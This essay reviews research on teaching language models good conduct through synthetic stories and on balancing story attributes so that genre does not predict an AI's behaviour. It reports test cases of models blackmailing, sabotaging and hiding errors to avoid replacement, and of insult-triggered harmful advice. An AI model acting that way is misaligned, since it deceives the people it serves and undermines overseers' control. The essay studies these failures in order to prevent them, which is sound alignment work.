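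It is unclear why 14 million tokens of stories helped Claude when hundreds of millions did so little for the other models. Tice's group suggest that their more successful documents may have worked because they resembled the test. They also point out that many of the tokens in fiction describe scenery and plot, and that a model with 6.9 billion parameters may be too small to apply a lesson from a low-stakes story to a high-stakes dilemma. Anthropic's models were more capable, and their first batch of stories featured superintelligent AIs, whose decisions presumably had higher stakes.

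The format of the tests may also affect the results, because a honeypot reads more like fiction than a two-option question does. The blackmail scenario, for example, is told through emails between named employees, one of whom is having an affair. A model that had learned to behave well mainly in narratives would do better on the honeypots than on the short questions. These results are therefore weaker evidence of general integrity than they appear, even though the stories and the tests had different plots. An ordinary, undramatic office task would better test whether the good behaviour extends beyond narratives.

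### Whose conduct the model learns

A model can learn that a character is good without acting as if it were that character. Kutasov and colleagues report two signs that this happens with Claude.

In the sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often under randomly chosen names than under its own. A name has no bearing on whether sabotage is wrong, so this is the clearest case in these studies of conduct that depends on an irrelevant cue. But this was the production model from before the story experiments, and its safety training had been mostly chat. The result therefore shows that good conduct can depend on the AI's name, but not that training on stories causes this.

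The other sign appeared after training on documents about the constitution. The model answered questions about values differently depending on whether researchers asked "what does Claude think" or "what do you think". Adding good examples of constitution-based chat did not remove the difference, which was still present in Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully identify with Claude. The XXF result is similar, since those stories seemed to help most when the prompt told the model it was one of the beings in them.

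Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tried to build that identification into training. They added short first-person reflections to about 10% of the documents used to pretrain a 3-billion-parameter model. In each reflection, an ideal assistant comments on the preceding text according to a written set of values. The marker that precedes each reflection also introduces the assistant in later chats. Half of the annotated text was harmful and half was a random sample of harmless text, so that the persona would not appear only in response to harmful material. The same concern about context applies to seeded stories.

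Chat training in the persona's voice then linked the persona to the assistant. The benefits shrank when the chat answers did not match the persona. The reflections are commentary, not fiction, but the results suggest that a character's values have more influence when later training links the character to the assistant.

A character's manner also affects how often the model shows that character's habits. In one experiment from *Story Imprinting*, researchers fine-tuned the open model Kimi-K2.6 on 8,000 stories about human characters. When told not to do something, helpful characters started talking about bees and dismissive characters started talking about crows. The researchers also trained models with the two habits swapped, in case one was easier to learn. In ordinary chats afterwards, the assistant showed the helpful characters' habit about half the time and the dismissive characters'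 habit about a tenth of the time. When a system prompt made the assistant dismissive, it showed the dismissive characters' habit more often than the helpful characters' habit.

The model had therefore learned both habits and tied each to a type of character. This is a persona learned from stories that depends on context, though the habit is trivial and the cue is the model's own manner. If the same is true of AI characters, honesty shown by a legendary machine or an angelic helper might influence a plain office assistant less than honesty shown by a character more like that assistant.

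Models also learn the conditions under which characters in stories behave a certain way. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on 6,000 stories, of which 100 (fewer than 2%) showed a helpful person giving subtly harmful advice after an insult. In later conversations on new subjects, the model gave harmful advice 16% of the time when the user insulted it and never when the user stayed polite. Before fine-tuning, it had responded to insults with harmful advice 0.3% of the time. However, the insult was part of the plot, and a model may learn less from an era or a tone that has no effect on events.

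### Values that spread and then fade

The most encouraging evidence that a value can spread beyond its original subject comes from documents about animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) used a seeded corpus of reports and policy documents. For each document, a program drew from lists of 50 institutions, 40 subject areas, 8 document types and 7 styles of reasoning, for 112,000 possible combinations. The documents presented concern for animals as part of competent work and repeated the same phrases about welfare across very different subjects.

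After training on about 3,000 documents, Llama 3.1 8B scored 77% on a 26-question test of compassionate reasoning about animals. It scored 40% when trained instead on questions and answers with similar content. The documents also increased its compassion towards humans, though they were not about humans. This suggests that the model had not tied compassion to institutional reports or to animals alone, as a developer using varied seeds would hope.

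The comparison with questions and answers is uneven, because the documents provided about 27 times as many relevant tokens. The test of compassion towards humans had only 15 questions. The documents' advantage also disappeared after the model trained on 5,000 unrelated examples of following instructions. The model may have lost the value, or the value may have become harder to trigger. Test questions written in the style of an institutional report could help show which.

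Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers of trading ships who follow an egalitarian charter even when a different choice would be more profitable. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the choice that followed the charter was also the most profitable. When the charter and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit reduced this to 13%.

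In chat, however, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often. The second version still recommended the charter but had mostly stopped using it to choose ships. Its documents linked dispatchers to the charter, while the few unambiguous examples of the task linked the task to profit. A developer who only asked a story-trained model about its values could miss this kind of failure.

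### Explanations for the fading effect

A model's good conduct could weaken outside the stories for at least four reasons, and more than one may apply. The model may have had too little training on the stories. The stories may have made AI misconduct more salient just by discussing it. The model may associate the good conduct with a fictional character rather than with itself. It may also have learned to tie good conduct to the context of the stories.

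OpenAI notes that 340 million tokens may be too few to produce the desired behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues found that the blackmail rate kept falling as they enlarged their corpus to 350 million tokens, so quantity has some effect. How much data is enough also depends on later training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that the advantage from their documents disappeared after a modest amount of further training, and Baines and colleagues found that even large increases in midtraining data usually mattered less than a few conflicting examples in fine-tuning.

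But dose alone doesn't explain where the effect appears. The OpenAI experiment used enough documents to make the models answer similar questions differently, but the documents made no average difference in agent tests. Minder and colleagues kept the dose fixed, giving one model the reflections throughout pretraining and another the same reflections only near the end. Only the model trained on them throughout made better choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Its advantage over the other model was about 4 percentage points in a small version of the experiment and 19 points in a larger one.

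Salience would explain why documents about bad AIs sometimes helped. Training on stories about AI misconduct might make a model more sensitive to it, however the stories end, which would make good conduct easier to train later. OpenAI suggests something like this because both copies trained on AI documents did at least as well as the third copy in every chat test. The results from Tice's group also fit this explanation, since their model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining chose bad actions less often after post-training than the model trained on ordinary web text.

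When Tice's group added the documents about bad AIs only during midtraining, though, the rate on the article questions after post-training was 42.3%, higher than with no added documents. Salience also predicts that good and bad documents should have similar effects, but they did not on the multiple-choice questions in either study. Salience may still have contributed to the Claude results. The comparison model for the 14 million tokens was not trained on any extra stories, so the experiment could not separate the effect of good AIs from the effect of training on more text about AIs.

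The explanation that models tie learned behaviour to a particular character has the most direct support. When researchers changed a name, a pronoun or the voice of the chat data, the model's conduct or stated values also changed. This explanation fits the XXF result well. It is less convincing for the OpenAI results, because those documents were about AIs in general and did influence the model when a multiple-choice question put it in the position of an AI. Perhaps the model identified with those AIs when answering the multiple-choice questions but not when answering ordinary requests, in which case the tie to the character would also depend on context.

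Learned context dependence fits the overall pattern in the OpenAI study, the difference between chats and tasks that Baines and colleagues found, and perhaps the success of Claude's stories on tests that read like drama. But compassion spread from animals to humans, which counts against a strong version in which a model applies a lesson only to the subject it was trained on.

Weaker results on unfamiliar tests do not prove that a model has learned a link between context and conduct, because it may have failed to apply what it learned to a new kind of task. To show that it had learned the link, researchers would have to vary how well context predicts conduct in the training data while keeping the amount of text, the characters and the final test the same. None of the studies of documents about AIs did this.

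### The closest experiment to a test of the link

An experiment in *Story Imprinting* comes closest, although its characters are human and the behaviour studied is a moral opinion. In each of 6,000 stories, a character argued either for protecting future generations or for helping people alive today. Small details, such as a Yale sweatshirt or a Wichita State cup, linked the character to an elite or a non-elite university. The researchers had a model write the stories with a placeholder and filled in the university afterwards, so that the model could not add wealth, location or anything else that might go with the name.

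They made three versions of the corpus and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on each. The table shows how often each resulting model favoured future generations in its answers to open questions.

| Link between university and opinion | Answers favouring future generations |
|---|---|
| Elite characters always favour future generations | 54.8% |
| Universities assigned at random | 27.5% |
| Elite characters always favour people alive today | 21.1% |

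A link between an irrelevant detail and an opinion therefore changed the assistant's own answers, even in conversations unrelated to stories. The results were less clear in a second test, where the model chose between fictional charities. It chose the future-focused charity 16.3% of the time before fine-tuning, 69.2% after fine-tuning on the random version and 71.8% after fine-tuning on the version in which elite characters favoured future generations. Most of the increase came from training on the stories, whether or not they contained the link.

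The experiment also measured only whether the link changed the assistant's answers in general, and the researchers think it did so because the assistant resembles people from elite universities. It did not test whether a gentle, historical or story-like prompt brings out integrity that a plain work request does not, which matters most for seeded stories about AI. Testing this would require varying both the link in the corpus and the cue in the test.

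Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to making such a corpus. *From Stories to Features*, a 2026 paper on finding concepts inside language models, describes more than two million short narratives that cost about $500 to generate. They combine 1,036 pairs of opposed traits with ten genres and five languages, and every combination includes stories for both traits, so genre does not predict which of the two a story shows. The same design, used with AI characters, could produce a corpus with no link between genre and conduct. Removing every memo in which the AI behaves well and every fable in which it behaves badly would create a second version in which those genres strongly predict conduct.

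## Balancing the seeds

A developer can weaken the link between context and conduct by balancing the seeds so that every era, form and tone occurs equally often with every principle. The seeds are balanced by principle because, in a corpus where every AI behaves well, the principle is the part of the conduct that varies from story to story.

### Single values, pairs and larger combinations

Checking each list of values separately is not enough. In an invented corpus of 1,000 stories, half are set in villages and half in offices. Half show an AI admitting a mistake and half show one accepting shutdown.

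| Principle | Village | Office | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits a mistake | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Accepts shutdown | 50 | 450 | 500 |
| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

Both attributes have *marginal balance*, meaning that each attribute's values occur equally often when it is counted alone. Yet the setting predicts the principle in nine stories out of ten. *Pairwise balance* requires every pair of values from two attributes to occur equally often, so each of the four inner cells would need 250 stories.

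Pairwise balance can still hide a link that involves three attributes. Suppose the seeds also specify a tone, and the corpus has equal numbers of these four kinds of story:

| Setting | Tone | Principle |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Gentle | Admits a mistake |
| Village | Tense | Accepts shutdown |
| Office | Gentle | Accepts shutdown |
| Office | Tense | Admits a mistake |

Every pair of values occurs in exactly one row, so neither the setting nor the tone alone predicts the principle, but together they determine it. The corpus therefore has no story in which an AI accepts shutdown in a tense office, which is where a deployed agent is most likely to need the lesson. *Full balance*, with all eight combinations equally common, would remove this link. But if training favours simple features, a model should learn a three-way link less readily than a link between one attribute and a principle,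 so balancing pairs is a sensible place to start.

### Designs for drawing the seeds

The simplest way to get full balance is *full crossing*, in which the program writes the same number of stories for every possible seed. Six attributes with seven values each have 7⁶ = 117,649 combinations. Writing one very short text for each would cost about $30 at the price reported in *From Stories to Features*. But stories of 10,000 words cost far more, and ten attributes with seven values each have 282 million combinations.

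An *orthogonal array* is a much smaller set of seeds that still has exact balance up to a chosen level. In an array of strength 2, every pair of values from any two attributes occurs equally often. For six attributes with seven values each, 49 seeds are enough, and a program can construct them in three steps:

1. Number the values of each attribute from 0 to 6.
2. List all 49 ways of choosing two numbers, i and j, from 0 to 6.
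3. For each choice, set the six attributes to i, j, i + j, i + 2j, i + 3j and i + 4j, keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

For i = 2 and j = 3, the seed is 2, 3, 5, 1, 4, 0. No other seed has 5 as its third value and 4 as its fifth. Those values require i + j = 5 and i + 3j = 4, modulo 7. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives 2j = −1, which equals 6 modulo 7, so j must be 3 and i must be 2. The same argument works for any two attributes because 7 is prime.

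Arrays of higher strength balance larger combinations and need more seeds.

| Design for six attributes of seven values | Seeds | What occurs exactly once |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal array, strength 2 | 49 | Every pair of values |
| Orthogonal array, strength 3 | 343 | Every combination of three values |
| Orthogonal array, strength 5 | 16,807 | Every combination of five values |
| Full crossing | 117,649 | Every combination of six values |

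If the principle is one of the six attributes, an array of strength 2 ensures that no single piece of context predicts it, and an array of strength 3 ensures that no pair does. A corpus of about 20,000 stories is large enough for the array of strength 5, with which the principle can be predicted only from all five pieces of context together.

Independent random draws come close to pairwise balance in a corpus that large. Each pair of values would usually occur 408 times, give or take 20. With only 49 random seeds, about 18 of the 49 pairs for any two attributes would be missing. The arrays are therefore most useful for small corpora, and for balancing combinations of three or more values. A developer who uses the 49-seed array many times should renumber the values at random for each round, because repeating the same 49 seeds would repeat the same three-way links.

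Exact balance is often impractical when the lists have different lengths. With seven eras, six forms and five tones, the number of seeds must be a multiple of 42, 35 and 30, so the minimum is 210, which is the full crossing. A *covering array* only requires every pair of values from different lists to occur at least once, which here takes 42 seeds. A tutorial from NIST (2019), the US standards institute, explains that covering arrays always exist, whereas orthogonal arrays do not exist for some configurations. Finding the smallest covering array is computationally hard, and practical tools produce ones that are nearly the smallest, according to IEEE's *Combinatorial Testing*.

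Covering arrays suit software testing, where a single test can reveal that a combination of settings crashes the program. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) also used combination coverage to choose training images of handwritten digits, and report in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* that it can select sets that make a model more robust. But a language model learns from how often things occur together. A corpus with 400 stories of shutdown on spaceships and one in an office covers both combinations but still has a strong correlation between shutdown and spaceships. A covering array can prevent gaps in coverage, but the developer still has to even out the counts.

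### Balancing the finished stories

The writer model and the filters can undo the balance of the seeds, so a developer may need to balance the corpus again after generation. A judge model labels the context and principle of each finished story, and a program counts how often each context occurs with each principle. Even a large corpus can have few or no stories for some combinations. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes 7,489 tests that engineers had written for spacecraft software with 82 variables. The tests missed at least one combination of values for 18% of the pairs of variables.

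The developer can then *resample*, for example by discarding stories from the larger groups until all groups are the same size. In the invented example, where the filter kept 900 shutdown stories in space opera but only 300 in pastoral settings, this would leave 1,200 of the 2,800 stories. The developer can instead *reweight*, so that training draws on the scarce stories more often. Reweighting keeps every story, but the model sees the same 300 pastoral shutdown stories repeatedly and may memorise them.

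When the stories are machine-written, a third option is to generate more of the scarce ones. The filter passed 30% of the pastoral shutdown drafts, so 500 more finished stories would take about 1,670 drafts. The extra stories may be a little odd, since they will have passed a judge biased against pastoral shutdown stories.

All of this depends on accurate labels. Suppose 80% of the stories about admitting mistakes are gentle and 20% are tense, the proportions are reversed for stories about shutdown, and the judge mislabels the tone of one story in five. If the developer resamples until the judge's labels are evenly split, 72% of the stories about mistakes will still be gentle, compared with 28% of the shutdown stories. The gap shrinks only from 60 percentage points to 44. The judge that Finke and colleagues used missed the requested style far more often than one time in five, though it had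 to choose from 23 styles rather than two.

### What balancing did for classifiers

Most of the evidence on balancing comes from image and text classifiers built between 2019 and 2023. Researchers divided the data into groups, one for each combination of label and irrelevant attribute, and measured *worst-group accuracy*, the classifier's lowest accuracy on any group.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) pasted photographs of birds onto new backgrounds. They put most waterbirds over water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. After ordinary training, a network classified 97.3% of the test pictures correctly, but only 60.0% for the combination of bird type and background on which it did worst.

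Their remedy was *group distributionally robust optimization*, or group DRO, which tries to minimise the error of the worst group instead of the average error. During training, each group has a weight that rises when the model does badly on that group, so its examples have more influence on the next updates. At first the method did not help a hair-colour classifier, whose worst-group accuracy stayed at 41.1%. The network had memorised its training pictures and made almost no errors on any group, so there was no worst group to give more weight to.

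Group DRO worked once Sagawa and colleagues added strong *regularisation*, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples. In their final comparison on the birds, worst-group accuracy was 63.7% with ordinary training, 88.0% with simple reweighting and 91.4% with group DRO. Average accuracy fell modestly under group DRO, from 97.0% to 93.5%.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) asked in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* whether such methods were needed. They tried 50 combinations of training settings for each method on four datasets and ran each combination five times. The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent.

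| Training method | Hair colour | Birds | Sentence pairs | Toxic comments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Discard examples to balance labels only | 79.9 | 82.4 | 64.9 | 51.2 | 69.6 |
| Reweight to balance groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Discard examples to balance groups | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

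Balancing the groups by discarding data came within two points of group DRO on average. Balancing only the labels, which resembles marginal balance, did worse than no balancing, perhaps because it discarded some of the few examples in the smallest groups. Reweighting needed regularisation. Without it, average performance fell by 12 points with reweighting, compared with 1.5 points with discarding.

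The sentence pairs are the exception, and may be the closest case to a varied story corpus. The task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and pairs containing words such as "never" were more likely to be contradictions. Most pairs contained no such word, so the spurious feature helped with only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that when a correlation is this mild, losing data can cancel the benefit of removing it. If genre predicts an AI's principle only weakly, discarding half the corpus to remove the link could do more harm than good.

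Group labels mattered most for choosing the final model. When Idrissi and colleagues chose the training settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer with perfectly balanced seeds would still need to test each context separately to know which training run had worked.

Group DRO itself is harder to apply to stories, because a classifier's error measures how well it has learned the label, while a language model's error measures how well it predicts the next word. That error may be higher for noir than for fables simply because noir is less predictable. Group DRO would then give more weight to noir, even if the model had learned as much about integrity from it as from fables.

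Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, balanced data while generating it, as a developer of seeded stories would. They had ChatGPT write training examples for four topic classifiers. When the prompt specified only a news topic, a location classifier labelled 68.01% of the articles as about North America and 0.69% as about Africa. They then drew a location, style, length and subtopic at random for each article, a method they call AttrPrompt. The locations became fairly even, and classifiers trained on the new data were about 6 to 10 percentage points more accurate across the four datasets.

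AttrPrompt's subtopic filter would be a mistake in a story corpus. Each topic had its own list of subtopics, and the filter removed any subtopic that also suited a similar topic. This strengthened the link between subtopic and topic, which helps when the aim is to tell topics apart, and it raised accuracy on product reviews from 61.67% to 66.08%. In stories about integrity, the equivalent filter would remove every setting that suited more than one principle, and those are the most important settings to include.

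*Story Imprinting* provides the evidence closest to stories about AI. It assigned universities to characters at random, which is a form of balancing, and this changed the opinions that the assistant learned. So balancing can change what a model learns from stories, at least when the attribute is a small detail and the behaviour is an opinion.

### Attributes that nobody listed

Developers can balance only the attributes they include in the seed table. They may balance era, form and tone but never think of weather, social class or the presence of a villain.

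If a program assigns principles to contexts at random, any unlisted feature that comes from the context will be roughly balanced across principles too. Village stories may contain more rain than office stories, but rain will be about as common in village stories about honesty as in village stories about shutdown. Clinical trials assign patients to treatments at random for the same reason.

Random assignment does not balance features that the writer model adds because of the principle, such as the villains in the XXF stories about racism and catastrophe. Once someone notices such a feature, the developer can make it an attribute and ask for equal numbers of stories with and without it. The developer can also add small details after the stories are written, as *Story Imprinting* did with universities.

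The writer model's prose style is another unlisted attribute, and it is the same in every seeded story. In the full training mixture, well-behaved AIs may therefore appear mostly in that model's style and badly behaved ones mostly in human writing. Using several writer models would weaken this correlation, though their styles may have much in common.

A different reply is to leave the data alone and change the training. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, propose a method called GRASP that needs no list of attributes. It applies to LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that learns a small addition to a model's weights, and works in three stages:

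1. Fine-tune the model as usual.
2. In each part of the model that changed, find the single direction that accounts for the largest share of the change.
3. Discard the fine-tuned model and train again from the original, removing from each update the part that lies along that direction.

In a 32-billion-parameter model, GRASP removed all the emergent misalignment caused by training on insecure code and kept 98% of the improvement on the coding task. In a much smaller model, it reduced misalignment from bad medical advice by a factor of about five. When Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a model on financial advice from right-leaning Reddit users, the method more than halved the resulting shift in the model's answers about politics.

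GRASP could backfire on stories about integrity. The mathematical argument for it assumes that the unwanted factor pushes the model in the same direction in every example and is more surprising to the model than the task. In the insecure code, that factor is the malicious character behind the code. In a seeded corpus, the most uniform feature could well be the AI's good character, since the genres vary, so the method might remove the lesson the developer wants to teach. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it.

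### Odd combinations that the writer model smooths over

A writer model asked for a comic story about shutdown may produce a solemn one, because solemn shutdown scenes are more common. The stories would then be more conventional than the balanced seeds specified.

Changes in tone between seed and story make tone correlate with principle only if they depend on the principle. If the writer model turns 40% of comic seeds into gentle stories whatever the principle, the corpus has fewer comic stories, but tone and principle remain uncorrelated. Suppose instead that each of two principles, shutdown and mistakes, has 1,000 comic seeds, and the model makes 500 of the shutdown stories solemn but only 100 of the stories about mistakes. That leaves 500 comic stories about shutdown and 900 about mistakes, so shutdown's share of the comic stories drops from 50% to 36%. The developer can find this gap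 by having a judge label the finished stories, subject to the judge's errors, and then request more comic shutdown stories.

### A balanced corpus in an unbalanced mixture

The model is also trained on the rest of the mixture, where balanced seeds may barely change the correlation between story context and AI behaviour. In the earlier invented mixture, AIs behaved well in 40% of the science fiction and 80% of the other texts. If a developer adds 40,000 stories about good AIs, half of them science fiction, the shares rise to 52% and 90%. The gap narrows only from 40 percentage points to 38.

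It is therefore better to balance the mixture, which may require a deliberately unbalanced seed corpus. Putting all 40,000 stories into science fiction would halve the gap to 20 points. The developer needs to know roughly how conduct varies by genre in the existing texts, and can estimate this by labelling a random sample of them.

Yu and colleagues also added their generated articles to real news that was heavily skewed towards North America, and the classifier's accuracy on topic labels rose from 83.80% to 87.47%. This is somewhat encouraging, but they did not report whether the combined data made the classifier less dependent on location.

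### The cost of forced combinations

Forcing every value to occur with every other will produce some bad, strained stories, and a model might learn less from them. Zhu and colleagues found that adding moderately varied machine-written data to a small real dataset could help a model, while highly varied data made the model worse. They varied the number of topics and did not force unlikely combinations, so their result is only suggestive here.

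AttrPrompt gives some evidence on the other side, at least for short news articles and product reviews. When Yu and colleagues fixed one attribute at a time, such as the style, they usually got a less accurate classifier than with random combinations of attribute values. Combining the best-performing value of each attribute into a single recipe also did significantly worse than random combinations.

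The developer can leave out combinations that are truly impossible. IEEE notes that NIST's free tool for generating covering arrays accepts rules that exclude them. These rules should refer only to context, so that conduct stays independent of it. For example, a rule can exclude emails in ancient Rome, and the program can then combine every remaining context with every principle equally often. This makes the mix of eras and forms less even, but it doesn't link any context to a particular principle.

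Where a principle does not fit a context as written, the developer should restate it more generally instead of excluding the pair. For example, an AI in an Olmec village cannot advise people to consult a lawyer, but it could recognise the limits of its knowledge and send them to someone more qualified, perhaps an elder who knows the customs about land.

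## Deliberately mismatched seeds and stated reasons

Balanced seeds spread each principle evenly over the contexts on a developer's lists. Mismatched seeds show AIs behaving well in contexts where the rest of the training mixture mostly shows them behaving badly, as in a thriller where the ship's computer could kill the crew but hands over the controls when asked. In the earlier invented mixture, a developer could halve the gap between genres by making every new story science fiction, the genre where AIs behaved worst.

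An alternative remedy is to keep the story contexts unchanged and explain in the text why the AI acts as it does, so that the model can learn a rule as well as a setting. Experiments on chat models provide some support for both remedies, but nobody appears to have tested either on the link between genre and conduct in stories about AI.

### Counterfactual film reviews

Mismatching is a form of *counterfactual data augmentation*, which adds altered copies of training examples to teach a model which features matter. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to turn negative film reviews into positive ones and vice versa, while keeping each review coherent and making no unnecessary changes. In one review of a sports film, a scene described as one of the worst ever became one of the wildest ever,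 and the rating changed from 3 stars out of 10 to 8.

The workers changed each review's verdict but not its genre, so genre no longer predicted the verdict once the originals and revised copies were combined. If 70 of 100 horror reviews are negative, the revised copies add 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, making 100 of each. The same holds for every other feature the workers leave unchanged, including unlisted features that balancing the seeds can miss.

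The table shows the effect on a small neural network of a kind common before today's language models.

| Reviews used for training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on revised reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.3% | 55.7% |
| Revised | 62.5% | 89.1% |
| Both | 81.7% | 92.0% |

BERT, an early pretrained language model, lost less accuracy on the revised reviews, so pretraining may already provide part of the benefit. In a follow-up, *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) report that models trained on both kinds of text appear to rely less on irrelevant words and to do better in new domains.

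Other results are mixed. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found that counterfactually augmented data can keep a model from learning valid features that the editors happened not to change, and can even strengthen existing spurious correlations. They blame a lack of variety in the edits. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, generated looser rewrites with larger changes, which in some settings improved sentiment classifiers more than careful human edits did. This is mildly encouraging for stories, since moving a story from a farm to a space station changes nearly every sentence.

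A developer of AI stories could copy the original method by keeping the thriller context and changing the AI's conduct. The web already has thrillers with bad AIs, so the developer would only have to write thrillers with good ones. The developer could instead keep the AI's conduct and change the context.

### ContextLift

Mai and Kaczér take the second approach with chat data. They study models that learn harmful advice in one field and then misbehave more widely whenever a prompt resembles that field. Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern behind apparently successful safety training.

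Their method, ContextLift, depends on separating the situation a user describes from the request the user makes. When a developer fine-tunes a model on bad security advice, the prompts describe security situations and request security advice, and the answers are all harmful. The generic safety examples that developers often mix in contain neither the situation nor the request. The model can therefore predict a harmful answer from either one, and adding more generic examples doesn't help, because none shows a security situation followed by a good answer.

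ContextLift builds the missing examples from text that the developer already has:

1. A program copies the opening sentences of the first user message in each fine-tuning example. It stops before the first sentence that contains a question mark or a phrase such as "can you" or "please".
2. It keeps the openings that have between 6 and 60 words.
3. It copies generic safety examples and attaches one opening to each copy, before the user's message in 70% of cases and after it in the rest.
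4. It leaves the good answers exactly as they were.

In one generic example, the user asks for the Instagram account of Elsa from the film *Frozen*. In its copy, the user first complains of being overwhelmed by security alerts on a laptop, then asks the same question and gets the same answer. No model writes any of this text, and nobody needs to know which fine-tuning examples are harmful.

Mai and Kaczér fixed the safety data at 20% of the size of the fine-tuning set, so that ContextLift could not do better just by using more of it. For 5,400 examples of bad advice, the comparison model received 1,080 generic safety examples. The ContextLift model received 540 of these and 540 copies with an opening attached.

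They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on bad advice about security, law or medicine, then asked it broad questions after a sentence that evoked the same field. In one prompt, the user mentions changing the administrators' passwords and then asks how to make a quick buck. The table shows the share of misaligned answers to such prompts. It also includes an ablation that varied what the copies contained.

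| Safety data added | Security | Legal | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.4% | 69.5% | 75.3% |
| Generic examples only | 18.9% | 41.9% | 58.2% |
| Half generic, half exact copies | 22.1% | 39.8% | 59.1% |
| Half generic, half copies with an everyday context | 6.0% | 15.3% | 22.3% |
| Half generic, half copies with a context from the fine-tuning data | 2.6% | 6.1% | 12.8% |

Repeating the safety examples without a context sentence did not help. Adding contexts from ordinary conversations, chosen without looking at the fine-tuning data, produced about three quarters of the improvement that full ContextLift achieved over exact copies. The model apparently learned mostly that a description of the user's situation should not determine how it behaves, whatever the situation is. If stories work similarly, a developer could get much of the benefit without identifying every context in which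 AIs behave badly.

The method also worked when bad advice made up only a tenth of the fine-tuning data. The rates under a cue were 7.5% to 18.3% with generic safety data and 2.0% to 4.1% with this method, even though only 31 to 77 of the 600 copies carried an opening from a bad example.

In the main experiment, the model still gave bad advice more than 90% of the time when users directly requested advice in the affected field, as it did with generic safety data. ContextLift separated the situation from the request but left the narrow behaviour in place. The equivalent for stories would be useful because a model could still write a murderous computer when a user asks for a thriller, but stop behaving like one when an ordinary email merely sounds like a thriller.

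The evidence comes from one 7-billion-parameter model, and a single judge model scored all the answers. The test cues came from the same fields as the lifted openings, though not from the same sentences. Insecure code barely affected this model, so Mai and Kaczér could not properly test cues such as output formats. They also read the remaining misaligned answers. In 74% to 90% of them, depending on the field, the model had ignored the question and given bad advice about the situation the user mentioned.

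Experiments on much larger models suggest the same. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on examples in which the assistant resists a temptation, and tried adding a system prompt that told the assistant to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. The prompt increases misconduct when used by itself, but they report that training on good responses to it reduced misconduct further.

The researchers also changed the reinforcement learning tasks that taught Claude to refuse harmful requests. Most of these tasks were plain chats. The researchers left the user's request unchanged and added definitions of software tools that were no help with it. Claude then improved somewhat faster on the honeypots, where an agent with tools faces a temptation. But the change also made the system prompts longer and more varied, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed. A story corpus could include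 similar irrelevant tools by giving some of its AIs an inbox, a ticket queue or a list of commands that the plot never uses.

### One decision in four settings

The story set below is a proposal, and no published experiment appears to have used one like it. The developer starts with a fixed set of facts. An AI that manages a food store has counted part of the stock twice, so there is food for 36 days, not 40. The person in charge is planning around the wrong figure, and she has said she will replace the AI after its next mistake. The AI could hide the error by serving a tenth less each day. In every version, it tells her at once, explains why she needs to know, and leaves the decision about its future to her.

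As a pastoral tale, the story might read:

> The counting engine in Mrs Tolley's barn had promised her that the barley would last forty days. On Monday, before the swallows were awake, it found that it had counted one bin twice, and the barley would last only thirty-six. Mrs Tolley had said that after one more mistake she would send for a new engine. If it measured out a tenth less each morning, nobody would ever have to know. She came in with her basket, and it told her about the bin. "You are planning on my number, and my number is wrong," it said. "You can decide whether to keep me."

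As noir:

> It had rained on Pier Street since Thursday, and the mission smelled of wet coats. The stock machine in the back had told Dunphy she had soup for forty nights. Some time after two it found that it had counted a crate twice, and there was only enough for thirty-six. Dunphy had a man ready to haul the machine away the next time it slipped. A tenth less in each bowl would cover the shortfall, and nobody on Pier Street measured the soup. Dunphy walked in and lit a cigarette. "I counted a crate twice," it said. "You've been making promises on a bad number. You can call your man if you want to."

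As a thriller about a rogue AI:

> HALBERD ran the station's doors, air and food. Commander Ruiz wore the key that would shut it down, and she had sworn to turn it after one more fault. At 03:12 HALBERD found that it had counted a pallet of rations twice, and the crew had food for thirty-six days, not forty. If it cut every meal by a tenth, no one would find out before the supply ship came. The lights in her cabin rose. Ruiz reached for the key. "I made a mistake in the food count," said the voice from the ceiling. "You are planning on a wrong number. The panel is unlocked, if you want to use that."

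And as a plain work log:

> 06:02 I recounted the canteen store and found that I had mistakenly counted pallet 17 twice on Sunday.
>
> 06:02 We have food for 36 days. I had told the site manager 40.
>
> 06:03 I could cut portions by 10% until the delivery, but I won't, because the manager is planning on the wrong figure and needs the right one.
>
> 06:04 I sent the manager both counts and the cause of the error.
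>
> 06:04 She has said that the next error will mean a new system, which is her decision to make.

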